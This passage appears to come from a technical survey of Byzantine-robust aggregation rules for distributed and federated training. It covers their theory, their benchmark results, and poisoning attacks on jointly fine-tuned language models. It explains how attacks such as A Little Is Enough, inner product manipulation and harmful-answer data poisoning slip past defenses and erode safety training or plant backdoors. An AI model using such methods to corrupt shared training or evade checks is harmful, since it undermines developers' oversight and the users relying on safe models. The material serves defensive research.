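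Blanchard and colleagues first proposed a slower version, which picks a winner, removes it and runs Krum again on the rest. They mentioned the faster version, which computes the scores only once, but left its proof as an open problem. Other researchers later proved that training with MultiKrum converges despite Byzantine copies. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) derived the first bounds on MultiKrum's robustness coefficient, a measure of worst-case error explained below. By then MultiKrum had become the more popular rule in practice.

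### Setting $f$ for each round

All these rules depend on the share of corrupted copies in a given round, which may be quite different from their share of the whole population. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) stresses this point for systems where copies come and go.

In the earlier example of ten copies sampled from a population that is 10% corrupted, a developer might set $f = 1$, the average number of corrupted copies per round. But about 26% of rounds will include two or more. Krum's condition allows at most $f = 3$ for ten copies, and about 1.3% of rounds will exceed that. In a run of 1,000 rounds, Krum's guarantee would not cover about 13.

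Those rounds won't necessarily ruin the model. According to the paper, the outcome also depends on what the corrupted copies send and how the honest updates are distributed.

### A corrupted update close to the honest ones

The −20 in the example is an easy target. An attacker who knows the rule would send something more ordinary, such as 0.85:

| Rule | Result if the corrupted copy sends −20 | Result if it sends 0.85 |
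|---|---|---|
| Mean | −2.00 | 0.98 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean, $f=1$ | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Krum, $f=1$ | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| MultiKrum, $f=1$, $m=6$ | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Krum does worse when the corrupted update is 0.85 than when it is −20, and worse than the plain mean. It selects the honest update of 0.9, because the 0.85 gives that update another close neighbor and lowers its score below that of the 1.0s. MultiKrum now discards the honest 1.2 as the outlier and keeps the 0.85.

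These errors are small because an attacker has to stay near the honest updates to be effective. The harm an attacker can do from there depends on how far apart the honest updates are.

### The robustness coefficient

Bareilles and colleagues measure this with a single number for each rule. Let $\bar{\Delta}$ be the average update of the $n-f$ honest copies, and let $V$ be the honest spread, the average squared distance of their updates from $\bar{\Delta}$. The robustness coefficient of a rule $F$ is

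$$\kappa^*(F) = \sup \frac{\|F(\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n) - \bar{\Delta}\|^2}{V}$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the rule's result and the honest average. $\sup$ means the worst case over all possible updates and every choice of which $n-f$ copies are honest.

In the seven-number example, the honest spread is about 0.017. The trimmed mean misses the honest average by 0.04, so its ratio is $0.04^2/0.017$, or about 0.1. The plain mean misses by 3, which gives a ratio of 540, and the attacker can make this ratio arbitrarily large. The plain mean's coefficient is therefore infinite, which restates the weakness of linear rules.

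The smallest coefficient any rule can have is $f/(n-2f)$, which Allouah and colleagues show with a short argument. Suppose ten copies take part, one is corrupted, nine updates are 0 and one is 1. If the corrupted copy sent the 1, the honest updates are all 0 and their spread is zero, so any rule with a finite coefficient must return exactly 0. If the corrupted copy instead sent one of the 0s, the honest updates are eight 0s and a 1, with an average of $1/9$ and a spread of $8/81$. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it still returns 0, which is now off by $1/9$. The ratio of the squared error to the spread is $(1/81)/(8/81) = 0.125$, which equals $f/(n-2f)$ for these values.

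The server cannot distinguish a corrupted copy from an honest one that has learned something the others have not, so it has to ignore both to be safe from corruption.

With ten copies, this floor rises from 0.125 for one corrupted copy to 0.33 for two, 0.75 for three and 2 for four. With five corrupted copies, half the total, no guarantee is possible.

For most rules, researchers know only upper and lower bounds on the coefficient. In the table below, the bounds for Krum and MultiKrum come from Bareilles and colleagues, who use the variant of Krum with the extra neighbor. Allouah and colleagues give the upper bounds for the trimmed mean and the median, and the lower bound for the median. The last column is the square root of the upper bound. The result can be at most that many honest standard deviations (the square root of the honest spread) from the honest average.

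| Rule, with $n=10$ and $f=1$ | Coefficient is at least | Coefficient is at most | Farthest from the honest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.125 | 0.84 | 0.9 |
| MultiKrum, $m=9$ | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Median | 0.8 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Krum | 0.8 | 6.6 | 2.6 |

For Krum, the upper bound is $(\sqrt{2}+1)^2 \frac{n-f}{n-2f}$, a slight improvement on the 6.75 that Allouah and colleagues had proved. For MultiKrum with $m = n-f$, it is

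$$\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\left(\sqrt{\frac{n-2f}{n-f}} + \sqrt{\frac{2f}{n-f}} + \frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2$$

Some of these ranges overlap a lot, so the table doesn't show which rule is best. MultiKrum could be better or worse than the trimmed mean. Bareilles and colleagues list finding the exact coefficients of the median and the trimmed mean as open problems.

The gap is much clearer in larger groups. With one corrupted copy out of 100, the trimmed mean's coefficient is at most 0.06, while those of the median and Krum are at least 0.98. Adding honest copies greatly improves the trimmed mean's worst case but barely improves that of the median or Krum.

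The median and Krum can let one corrupted copy decide the result. Suppose five honest copies send −1 and five send +1, so their average is 0. If a corrupted copy also sends +1, six of the eleven updates are +1, and both the median and Krum return +1. The trimmed mean returns 0.11 and the plain mean returns 0.09. The corrupted update is identical to half the honest ones, so the server has no grounds for rejecting it.

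One extreme update therefore cannot take over the shared model under any of these rules. A corrupted copy can still influence the result, but the limit on its influence grows in proportion to how much the honest updates differ.

More data per copy helps when all the copies draw from the same source, because their updates then become more alike. For a class of simple learning problems, Yin and colleagues proved that no method can reduce the final error below the order of

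$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{Nn}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the corrupted fraction and $N$ is the number of training examples per copy. The first term is the corrupted copies' contribution, and four times as much data per copy halves it. The trimmed mean reaches this limit, apart from minor factors. Their bound for the median has an extra term of order $1/N$, because the median of a lopsided set of values differs from its mean even when nobody is attacking.

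### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The coefficient describes a single round. Allouah and colleagues also proved what happens over a whole training run. Let $L_H(w)$ be the average loss of the honest copies, each measured on its own data, when the shared weights are $w$. The gradient $\nabla L_H(w)$ shows how steeply this loss changes as the weights change, and it is zero where the loss is flat. After $T$ rounds with a rule whose coefficient is at most $\kappa$, the server can pick out a model $\hat{w}$ with

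$$\|\nabla L_H(\hat{w})\|^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(L_H(w_0) - L^*)}{T}$$

$G^2$ is an upper limit on the spread of the honest gradients, at any setting of the weights. $L$ measures how quickly the gradient can change, $w_0$ is the starting model, and $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss. The second term shrinks to zero as training goes on, but the first does not.

With ten copies and one corrupted, the first term is at most about $3.4\,G^2$ for the trimmed mean and $26\,G^2$ for Krum. These limits are loose enough that the starting model might already satisfy them if the honest copies have quite different data, and the theorem then doesn't guarantee any improvement.

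Better mathematics won't remove the first term. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) separated two reasons why honest updates differ. Each copy computes its gradient from a small random sample of its data, which adds noise, and the copies have different data. If each copy sends a running average of its recent gradients instead of the latest one, the error from noise fades as training continues. The error from different data remains, and they proved that these methods can't avoid it.

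Blanchard and colleagues' earlier theorem for Krum assumes that all honest copies draw from the same data, so their updates differ only because of noise. Even then, with ten copies and one corrupted, the theorem applies only while the true gradient is more than about 4.8 times the standard deviation of an honest update. As training approaches a good solution, the gradient shrinks but the noise doesn't, so the theorem stops applying near the end of training. The corrupted copy can then exploit the noise to bias Krum's choice, and backdoors inserted at this stage tend to last longest.

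All these theorems assume that each copy sends one gradient, or a running average of gradients, in every round. In federated averaging and DiLoCo, a copy takes many training steps before sending its update, so the update drifts further toward that copy's own data. The limit for a single round still holds because it applies to any list of numbers, but the convergence theorem doesn't directly apply.

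A small gradient is also weak evidence of how the model behaves, because the loss can be flat at a mediocre model as well as at a good one. Ideally, a robust method would get close to the lowest possible honest loss. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) defines robustness this way, but for neural networks it too requires only a nearly flat point.

A model can reach the lowest possible honest loss $L_H$ and still have a backdoor, because $L_H$ covers only the honest copies' data. If the backdoor's trigger never appears in that data, a model with the backdoor can have exactly the same loss as one without it.

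Krum can also choose an update with one extreme weight, because it measures distance over all the weights together. Suppose a model has a million weights, and honest updates vary independently in each by a standard deviation of 0.001. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2. A corrupted copy could send the honest average with a single weight shifted by 0.9. Its squared distance from each honest update would be about 1.8, so Krum would choose it, even though that weight is 900 standard deviations from the honest average. With ten copies and one corrupted, the median and the trimmed mean would limit the shift in that weight to about two standard deviations, but the attacker could still move all million weights slightly in a direction of its choice.

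In these theorems, "honest" means only that a copy followed the training procedure. Composer's copies would have counted as honest even while its flawed reward was training them to make invalid tool calls. If nine out of ten copies learn the same bad behavior this way, a robust rule keeps the shared model close to those nine and treats the tenth as the outlier.

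## Where robust rules fail when honest copies differ

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum depend only on how the updates compare with one another, not on whether any of them is harmful. They therefore let a corrupted update affect the result if it resembles the honest ones, and exclude an honest update that resembles none of the others.

In the seven-number example, six honest copies send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0. A corrupted seventh copy could send 0.8, exactly what one of the honest copies sent. But if the seventh copy is honest and sends 5 because it has learned something true that the others haven't, the right answer is the average of all seven, 1.57.

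| | Seventh copy corrupted, sends 0.8 | Seventh copy honest, sends 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest average | 1.00 | 1.57 |
| Mean | 0.97 | 1.57 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean, $f=1$ | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Krum, $f=1$ | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| MultiKrum, $f=1$, $m=6$ | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Every robust rule in the table makes a bigger error when an honest copy sends 5 than when a corrupted copy sends 0.8. The trimmed mean would return 1.04 whether the seventh copy sent 1.3 or 5,000.

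This is a serious loss if the copies synchronize in order to share rare lessons. Suppose one copy of a coding assistant spends a week on an obscure database fault and finds the cause. Its update is valuable because no other copy has anything like it, but the rules discard it for the same reason. The lesson gets through only when enough copies have learned it separately. With one value trimmed from each end, the trimmed mean keeps one 5 if two copies send it. The median reaches 5 only when four of the seven copies send it, and by then most copies have already learned the lesson.

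The drawback also appears in real training. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 images divided unevenly among 1,000 clients, apparently with no attackers. Plain averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy, MultiKrum 86.2%, the median 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%. Most of the robust rules therefore lost little overall accuracy. But accuracy on ten common kinds of object would hardly change if a rule discarded something that one client in a thousand had learned.

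### How much corruption training can survive

The convergence theorem in the previous section relied on $G^2$, an upper limit on how much the honest gradients differ at any setting of the weights. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues point out that such a limit may not exist even for a tiny problem. For example, suppose a model with one weight $\theta$ predicts $\theta x$ from an input $x$. One honest copy has a single example, with input 1 and correct answer 0, so its gradient is $\theta$. The other honest copy has a single example with input 0 and correct answer 1. The weight can't affect that prediction, so this copy's gradient is always 0. The average gradient is $\theta/2$ and the honest spread is $\theta^2/4$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ moves away from zero.

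They therefore allow the spread to grow along with the average gradient:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \|\nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L_H(w)\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla L_H(w)\|^2$$

Here $H$ is the set of honest copies and $L_i$ is copy $i$'s loss on its own data. $G^2$ is now the disagreement that remains where the average gradient is zero, and $B$ sets how fast disagreement grows as the average gradient gets longer. In the two-copy problem, the disagreement always equals the squared length of the average gradient, so $G = 0$ and $B = 1$.

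With this definition, they proved that no training method can guarantee any limit on the error unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2}$$

This threshold is called the breakdown point. At $B = 0$ it is 1/2, as in the older theory. At $B = 1$ it is 1/3, so three corrupted copies out of nine are too many. At $B = 3$ it is 1/11, so even one corrupted copy out of ten exceeds it.

Suppose a fraction $q$ of the honest copies have learned a rare lesson and all send the same update, while the others send zero. Then $B^2 = (1-q)/q$, so $B$ is 1 if half of them have learned it and 3 if one in ten has. Substituting this into the condition gives $f < q(n-f)$, which means that the corrupted copies must be fewer than the honest copies that know the lesson. This makes sense because a server that allows for $f$ corrupted copies has to allow for the possibility that any group of $f$ or fewer copies made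 the lesson up.

The general proof uses a similar ambiguity. One group of $f$ copies has data that pulls the model strongly toward some distant point $z$. Another group of $f$ copies pulls it just as strongly toward zero, and the remaining copies pull it weakly toward zero. Either of the two strong groups could be the corrupted one. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so any model it chooses will be bad in at least one of them. At or above the breakdown point, $z$ can be arbitrarily far away while the honest copies stay within the limit on their spread.

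Training doesn't work perfectly right up to the threshold and then collapse. Below the breakdown point, the honest loss can still end up above its minimum by at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu} \cdot \frac{f}{n - (2+B^2)f} \cdot G^2$$

where $\mu$ again measures how strongly the objective pulls the model toward its best point. With 100 copies and $B = 3$, going from five corrupted copies to nine multiplies this unavoidable error by 81. At $B = 0$, the same change only doubles it.

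The proof covers simple bowl-shaped losses, and a guarantee that also covers the more complicated losses of neural networks can't be any better. A bigger practical problem is that $B$ is hard to measure. Allouah and colleagues had to approximate it even for a simple classifier, so a developer can't easily work out how many bad copies a particular system could tolerate.

The predicted weakness did appear in an experiment. Ten honest workers trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits, and each worker had images of only one digit. Between one and nine corrupted workers sent their gradients with the signs reversed, which is one of the simplest attacks. The server combined the updates using the trimmed mean, the median, Krum or the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates). Before each of these, it applied nearest neighbor mixing, which replaces every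 update with an average of the updates closest to it and is meant to help with this kind of uneven data. All four methods still failed once more than a quarter of the workers were corrupted, which means four or more corrupted workers alongside the ten honest ones.

### Attacks from inside the honest spread

More careful attackers measure how much honest updates vary and stay within that range. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a well-known attack of this kind, A Little Is Enough, in *SoK*. For each weight, the attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates from what their own copies would have sent if they were uncorrupted. All the corrupted copies then send the mean shifted by $z$ standard deviations.

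The attackers choose $z$ so that enough honest copies happen to lie even farther out on the same side. If those honest copies and the corrupted ones together form a majority, the median must land at the attackers' value or beyond it. For honest values that follow a bell curve, this limits $z$ to

$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n - \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor}{n - f}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. With 50 copies, a majority is 26. If 24 are corrupted, they need only two honest copies farther out, and $z$ can be about 1.4. With ten corrupted copies, they need 16, and $z$ drops to about 0.25. With five, it is about 0.08.

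Another attack, called inner product manipulation, exploits a gap in the guarantees. The robustness coefficient limits how far the result can be from the honest average, but it doesn't ensure that the two point in the same direction. When the honest average is small compared with the spread, as it tends to be late in training, a result can be well within the limit and still move the model in the wrong direction. The attackers try to make the inner product of the result and the honest average negative, which means that the two point in broadly opposite directions. To do this, each corrupted copy sends the sum of the honest updates multiplied by a small negative number.

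Suppose six honest copies send updates of −0.4, −0.3, 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 for one weight, which average +0.1. A corrupted copy sends −0.1, which is −1/6 of their sum. With $f = 1$, Krum selects the corrupted update because it has the lowest score, 0.23 against 0.30 for the runner-up. The server therefore lowers a weight that the honest copies would on average have raised. The median of the seven updates is zero, so using it would leave the weight unchanged. Krum's result is only about half a standard deviation from the honest average and violates no guarantee.

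Attackers can do harm even by sending a genuine update. In the mimic attack, every corrupted copy repeats the same honest copy's update, so the honest copy's data counts several times. Comparing updates can't show anything wrong with the repeated one, because it is an honest update.

These errors are small in any one round, but they add up because the attackers keep pushing in the same direction, while random variation partly cancels out. Suppose chance moves the model one unit forwards or backwards each round, the attackers push it a steady 0.1 units in one direction, and nothing pulls it back. After 100 rounds, chance and the attackers have each typically moved the model about 10 units. After 10,000 rounds, chance has typically moved it about 100 units and the attackers have moved it 1,000.

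Part of the error remains however long training lasts. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, proved that for an aggregation rule of given quality, this part is at least of the order of $\sqrt{\delta}\,\zeta$, where $\delta$ is the fraction of corrupted (Byzantine) copies and $\zeta$ is a limit on how much honest gradients differ. Halving the differences between honest copies would therefore lower this minimum as much as removing three quarters of the corrupted copies.

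Attackers can also coordinate. In *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) used a central server to adjust all the malicious updates to the defense in use, which cut accuracy from over 90% to below 10%. However, comparing each client's updates with its own past updates exposed the attackers.

### Results from FLPoison

Researchers usually test a new defense against a few attacks they choose themselves. Zhang and colleagues built a common benchmark, FLPoison, and ran 15 attacks against 17 defenses on two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and the other for CIFAR-10. They tested each combination with similar data on every client and with an uneven split, in which a client might have many images of some classes and few of others.

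The share of malicious clients was high. Apparently 24 of 50 were malicious when clients synchronized after every training step, which is one more than Krum's original theorem allows, and apparently 4 of 20 were malicious when clients made several passes over their local data between synchronizations.

Eight of the attacks aimed to degrade the model's overall performance rather than plant a particular behavior. The table shows the remaining accuracy on MNIST with synchronization at every step, averaged over the defenses.

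| Attack | Similar data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 93.7% |
| Random noise | 58.0% | 66.2% |
| A Little Is Enough | 88.7% | 31.6% |
| Inner product manipulation | 67.3% | 42.1% |
| MinMax | 87.2% | 27.6% |

In the MinMax attack, the attackers make their update as extreme as they can while keeping it no farther from any honest update than the two most different honest updates are from each other. This attack and A Little Is Enough did modest damage when the honest clients were alike and enormous damage when they weren't. Uneven data alone lowered performance by only about three points, so it did harm mostly by letting the attackers send more extreme updates. Random noise, which doesn't depend on hiding among honest updates, became slightly less effective when the data was uneven.

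A Little Is Enough had a much weaker effect on CIFAR-10, where accuracy with uneven data was 57.7% under the attack and 63.0% without it. Zhang and colleagues think the formula for $z$ gave too small a value for this dataset, and that the attackers would have had to adjust it by hand.

The rules from the previous section mostly did badly against these general attacks. On MNIST, across both ways of dividing the data and both training schedules, plain averaging, which has no defense, kept an accuracy of 62.4%. The median did better, at 72.5%, but the trimmed mean (59.1%), Krum (58.4%) and MultiKrum (57.2%) did worse. Almost half the clients were malicious in many of these tests, which may explain the poor results.

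The other seven attacks were targeted, and nearly all of them planted backdoors. This table gives their average success rate on MNIST, where lower is better for the defender:

| Rule | Similar data | Uneven data | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 84.3% | 69.1% | 76.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 78.7% | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| Median | 40.3% | 44.5% | 42.4% |
| MultiKrum | 15.4% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| Krum | 15.9% | 42.4% | 29.1% |

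Krum and MultiKrum performed best overall, but that is because of their results in the tests with similar data. Uneven data roughly tripled the attackers' success against both. The trimmed mean offered very little protection with either kind of data.

Krum and MultiKrum did better on CIFAR-10, where they held targeted attacks to about 9% on average and uneven data made almost no difference. The median (54.5%) was hardly better than plain averaging (57.9%), and the trimmed mean (62.2%) was worse. Krum lost 10 to 14 points of ordinary accuracy when the data was uneven, while MultiKrum's accuracy stayed close to that of plain averaging. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defense exists for uneven data, which fits the MNIST results better than it fits MultiKrum's on CIFAR-10. The clearest exception they found against general attacks is FLTrust, which compares each update with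 one that the server computes from its own clean data.

They also found that general attacks did more damage when clients synchronized at every step, and they suggest that frequent merging lets small deviations accumulate. But the share of malicious clients apparently fell from 48% in those runs to 20% in the runs with longer local training, which could easily explain the difference. Targeted attacks on MNIST tended to succeed more often with longer local training, even though fewer clients were malicious. When clients had similar data, for example, the attacks' success rate against the median rose from 21.1% to 59.4%. Federated averaging and DiLoCo both rely on long local training, but the results on CIFAR-10 were mixed, so this is only weak evidence about such systems.

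In a separate test on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of malicious clients from 5 to 24 out of 50, and accuracy under Krum fell by about 35%. How worrying these numbers are therefore depends a lot on how many copies an attacker can realistically control.

### How many copies an attacker can control

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that most of this research assumes unrealistically powerful attackers. Papers on attacks commonly assume that the attacker controls 25% of the clients. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. Buying that many at about $25 each would cost over $6 billion. The attacker could instead rent a network of hacked phones or compromise a popular app, but would still have to get past malware detection and keep the malicious code working each time Google changed its training software.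 Someone with that much access to people's phones could make more money from bank fraud.

They consider it realistic for an attacker to plant bad data on up to 0.1% of clients, or to take full control of up to 0.01%. They then designed stronger attacks than the existing ones and tested them at these levels, with 1,000 to 34,000 clients in total and 25 to 50 taking part in each round.

With bad data on 0.1% of clients, plain averaging lost 2.0 points of accuracy on handwritten characters, 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on shopping records. When attackers fully controlled 0.01% of clients, it lost 10.0, 3.7 and 9.0 points respectively. The paper calls this highly robust, which seems too strong when one client in 10,000 can cause a ten-point loss. At that share, with 50 clients per round, a malicious client takes part in only about one round in 200.

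Their case for simple defenses is stronger. Even with 1% of clients compromised, the attacks lowered the accuracy of robust systems by less than one point in most settings, and norm clipping protected the model as well as the sophisticated rules did. Limiting how much data each client may contribute was also very effective against planted data.

Norm clipping treats rare lessons better, too. If the server in the seven-number example limits every update to a length of 2, the honest 5 becomes a 2 and the average is 1.14, still well below the unclipped average of 1.57. A copy that keeps sending the same lesson can get it across over several rounds, but a persistent attacker can do the same. If bad copies are as rare as Shejwalkar and colleagues believe, clipping looks like the better choice for a system meant to spread unusual knowledge.

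Their experiments only cover attacks that lower the model's general accuracy, so they don't show how dangerous backdoors are. Dao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about part of the backdoor research. They found that many studies assume unrealistic attackers, and that bugs in the published code of several attacks had inflated the results. In their own tests, several popular attacks and defenses performed worse than reported. They recommend drawing each round's clients from a large pool, so that any one attacker rarely takes part.

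Zhang and colleagues object that testing only small numbers of malicious clients doesn't show what larger groups could do. This objection matters little for a phone keyboard with a billion users but quite a lot for smaller systems. One corrupted copy out of ten is 10%, a hundred times the highest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones. An attacker who can alter network traffic might also change many clients' updates without breaking into any of them.

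Shejwalkar and colleagues think participants in small groups of organizations, such as banks or hospitals, are unlikely to send malicious updates, because contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software. They also found that planted data had no effect in such groups, even under plain averaging. The same reasoning would apply to a company that runs ten copies of a language model in its own data centers. The company would have good reason to expect few attackers, but contracts don't prevent a copy from drifting.

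## Corrupted updates in jointly trained language models

FLPoison and most earlier tests of robust aggregation rules used small image classifiers. Several groups have since run similar tests on language models that clients fine-tune together by exchanging adapters. The corrupted updates in these tests either make the shared model help with harmful requests or plant a backdoor in it.

### A safety attack on a shared chat model

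In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They started from the version without safety training, so the shared model had to learn from the clients' data to refuse harmful requests. Ten clients held 500 examples each. The seven honest clients had real conversations between people and chatbots from one of two public collections, LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The three malicious clients had harmful requests paired with answers that complied in detail. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked three clients at random, and each trained for ten steps and sent back its adapter.

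The malicious clients ran the normal training code and didn't scale up their updates, so the attack was only data poisoning. The harmful examples took little effort to get. They came from BeaverTails, a public dataset made for safety research, or from another language model that Ye and colleagues asked to write them.

They then sent the shared model a standard set of harmful requests called AdvBench and scored the replies in two main ways. The rule-based score searches each reply for set phrases, such as the usual wording of a refusal. The MD-Judge score comes from a language model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe. Both give a percentage of safe replies, so higher is better. These are the results when the malicious clients used BeaverTails:

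| | LMSYS-Chat, rule-based | LMSYS-Chat, MD-Judge | WildChat, rule-based | WildChat, MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, averaging | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.0 | 43.3 |
| Attack, averaging | 49.8 | 26.0 | 38.7 | 12.3 |
| Attack, median | 48.7 | 23.9 | 41.4 | 10.6 |
| Attack, trimmed mean | 46.0 | 26.4 | 41.4 | 14.0 |
| Attack, Krum | 55.4 | 27.9 | 40.0 | 9.4 |

Krum scored highest of these rules, at 55.4, recovering about a sixth of the points lost to the attack. The shared model's helpfulness score on ordinary requests hardly changed (4.19 without the attack and 4.14 with it), so a developer who tested only ordinary performance would not have noticed the attack. The attack also cut the rule-based score of a second model, Mistral-7B, from 89.8 to 45.8.

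Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to the similarity between what honest and malicious clients teach the model. In a typical attack on an image classifier, a malicious client labels cats as dogs, which pushes the weights against the honest clients' updates. Here, the honest clients mostly teach the model to follow instructions and answer in detail. The malicious clients teach it to do the same with harmful instructions, so the two kinds of update look similar in weight space.

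To check this, they ran the attack with ten clients holding five kinds of data, three of them honest and two malicious, and measured how closely each pair of updates pointed in the same direction. The malicious updates did not form a separate group. Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients and some weight to malicious ones. (The original Krum keeps only one update, so this version was evidently closer to MultiKrum.)

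### Three updates per round

An attack by three malicious clients out of ten is much stronger than one by a single corrupted copy. When three of the ten clients are sampled each round, 22 of the 120 possible draws include at least two malicious clients, so the malicious clients would have had a majority in about 18 of the 100 rounds. No rule that relies on an honest majority can be expected to help in those rounds.

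Krum had a more basic problem, because it needs at least five updates to tolerate one corrupted copy. With only three, each update's score would include no neighbors, so Ye and colleagues must have set $f$ to zero or changed the rule.

The trimmed mean results are also odd. Removing the highest and lowest of three values leaves the median, so the two rules should have given identical results. But in the runs with WildChat and machine-written harmful examples, the rule-based score was 40.0 for the median and 31.9 for the trimmed mean. Plain averaging scored 30.6, so perhaps the trimmed mean wasn't trimming anything.

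Ye and colleagues also ran the attack with 50 and 100 clients. The rule-based score fell from 77.1 to 40.6 with 50 clients and from 79.2 to 37.3 with 100, and Krum raised it only to about 45 in both cases. These runs may not answer the objections above, because 30% of the clients were still malicious and the paper doesn't give the number that took part in each round. If it was still three, malicious clients had a majority in about 21% of rounds, slightly more than before, and Krum still had too few updates.

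A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix is more useful here, because it includes a run with just one malicious client out of ten. These are the rule-based scores with WildChat and BeaverTails, where the score without an attack was 79.0:

| Malicious clients out of ten | Averaging | Krum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8 | 47.7 |
| 2 | 36.2 | 53.1 |
| 3 | 38.7 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 34.0 | 36.9 |

A single malicious client takes part in about 30 of the 100 rounds, and two honest clients outnumber it every time. It still lowered the score by 24 points under plain averaging, so malicious majorities in the sample can't be the whole explanation. Krum's score rises when a second malicious client joins, which is hard to explain as an effect of the attack. Differences of about five points may therefore be noise, but the 24-point drop is much larger. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Cloud*,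 also found that a single malicious participant can seriously damage the safety training of a jointly trained language model.

### When every client takes part

Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024), in *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, avoided the sampling problem by having all 15 clients take part in every round. They also used models that had already had safety training. In their main test of robust rules, three clients trained a small Microsoft model, Phi-3.5-Mini, on harmful answers, while the other twelve trained it on medical questions, on mathematics problems, or on a mixture in which six clients had each. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 1.3% of the AdvBench requests. After 20 rounds, the percentages were as follows, so here lower is better:

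| Rule | Medical data | Mathematics data | Half the clients each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 83.5 | 49.5 | 77.5 |
| Median | 84.5 | 40.5 | 80.0 |
| DnC | 1.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0 | 3.0 | 81.0 |

DnC finds the direction in which the updates differ most and discards the updates farthest along it. ClippedClustering limits the length of each update, groups the updates by direction and keeps the largest group. Li and colleagues didn't test Krum, although 15 updates with three corrupted would have met its size condition.

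The median failed even though honest copies outnumbered malicious ones by four to one. Suppose all three malicious copies send a low value for some weight. The median of the 15 values is then the fifth lowest of the 12 honest ones. If honest values follow a bell curve, that is typically about 0.3 standard deviations below their average. The plain mean falls by the same amount if the malicious values are 1.5 standard deviations below the honest average, so in that case the median offers no advantage. A shift of this size is small for one weight, but the malicious copies can shift any of the adapter's 30 million weights this way in every round.

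The other two rules stopped the attack completely when all the honest clients had medical data, but both failed when half of those clients had mathematics data instead. The biggest difference between updates was then probably between medicine and mathematics, so a rule that looks for the biggest difference would have found that one and missed the attack. Similar data among the honest clients doesn't guarantee success, though. DnC did worse than plain averaging when they all had mathematics data.

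Li and colleagues also tested one and five malicious clients out of 15, using plain averaging and four models. In most runs with LoRA adapters, the share of harmful answers rose from under 4% to over 70% by the 20th round. Methods that trained even fewer weights were less vulnerable, with harmful answers typically reaching 40% to 60%, but the models also learned less about medicine.

These effects are large for a small minority of clients, whereas a single unscaled update barely affected the image classifiers. In the toy model of repeated pushes, a persistent attacker gets farthest when honest copies undo little of the shift in each round (a small $r$). This may explain the difference, because training on medical questions does almost nothing to restore refusals. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, three malicious clients took part for only the first five rounds and raised the rate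 of harmful answers to as much as 57% on AdvBench. Nine honest clients then continued medical training for about six more rounds, but the rate stayed roughly the same, so $r$ was apparently close to zero for this behavior.

### Recognizing the harmful updates

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that answering harmful requests does not look entirely the same in weight space as answering ordinary ones, so inspecting the updates might separate them. Tao, Tian and colleagues repeated the attack on two newer models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, again with ten clients and three sampled per round. The standard rules did somewhat better than before on Qwen. With LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails and three malicious clients, the attack cut Qwen's rule-based score from 97.7 to 60.8, and MultiKrum raised it to 72.9. On Llama, MultiKrum raised the score from 51.7 to 60.2 with LMSYS-Chat, but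 lowered it from 49.4 to 46.0 with WildChat.

They then trained a linear classifier to tell harmful updates from harmless ones, using labelled examples they had produced in advance. Its only inputs are the $B$ grids of the adapters in the model's first layer. The best version caught more than 99% of the harmful updates and flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless ones. When the server gave suspicious updates less weight, the scores returned to 91.9 for Llama and 97.9 for Qwen, about the same as with no attackers.

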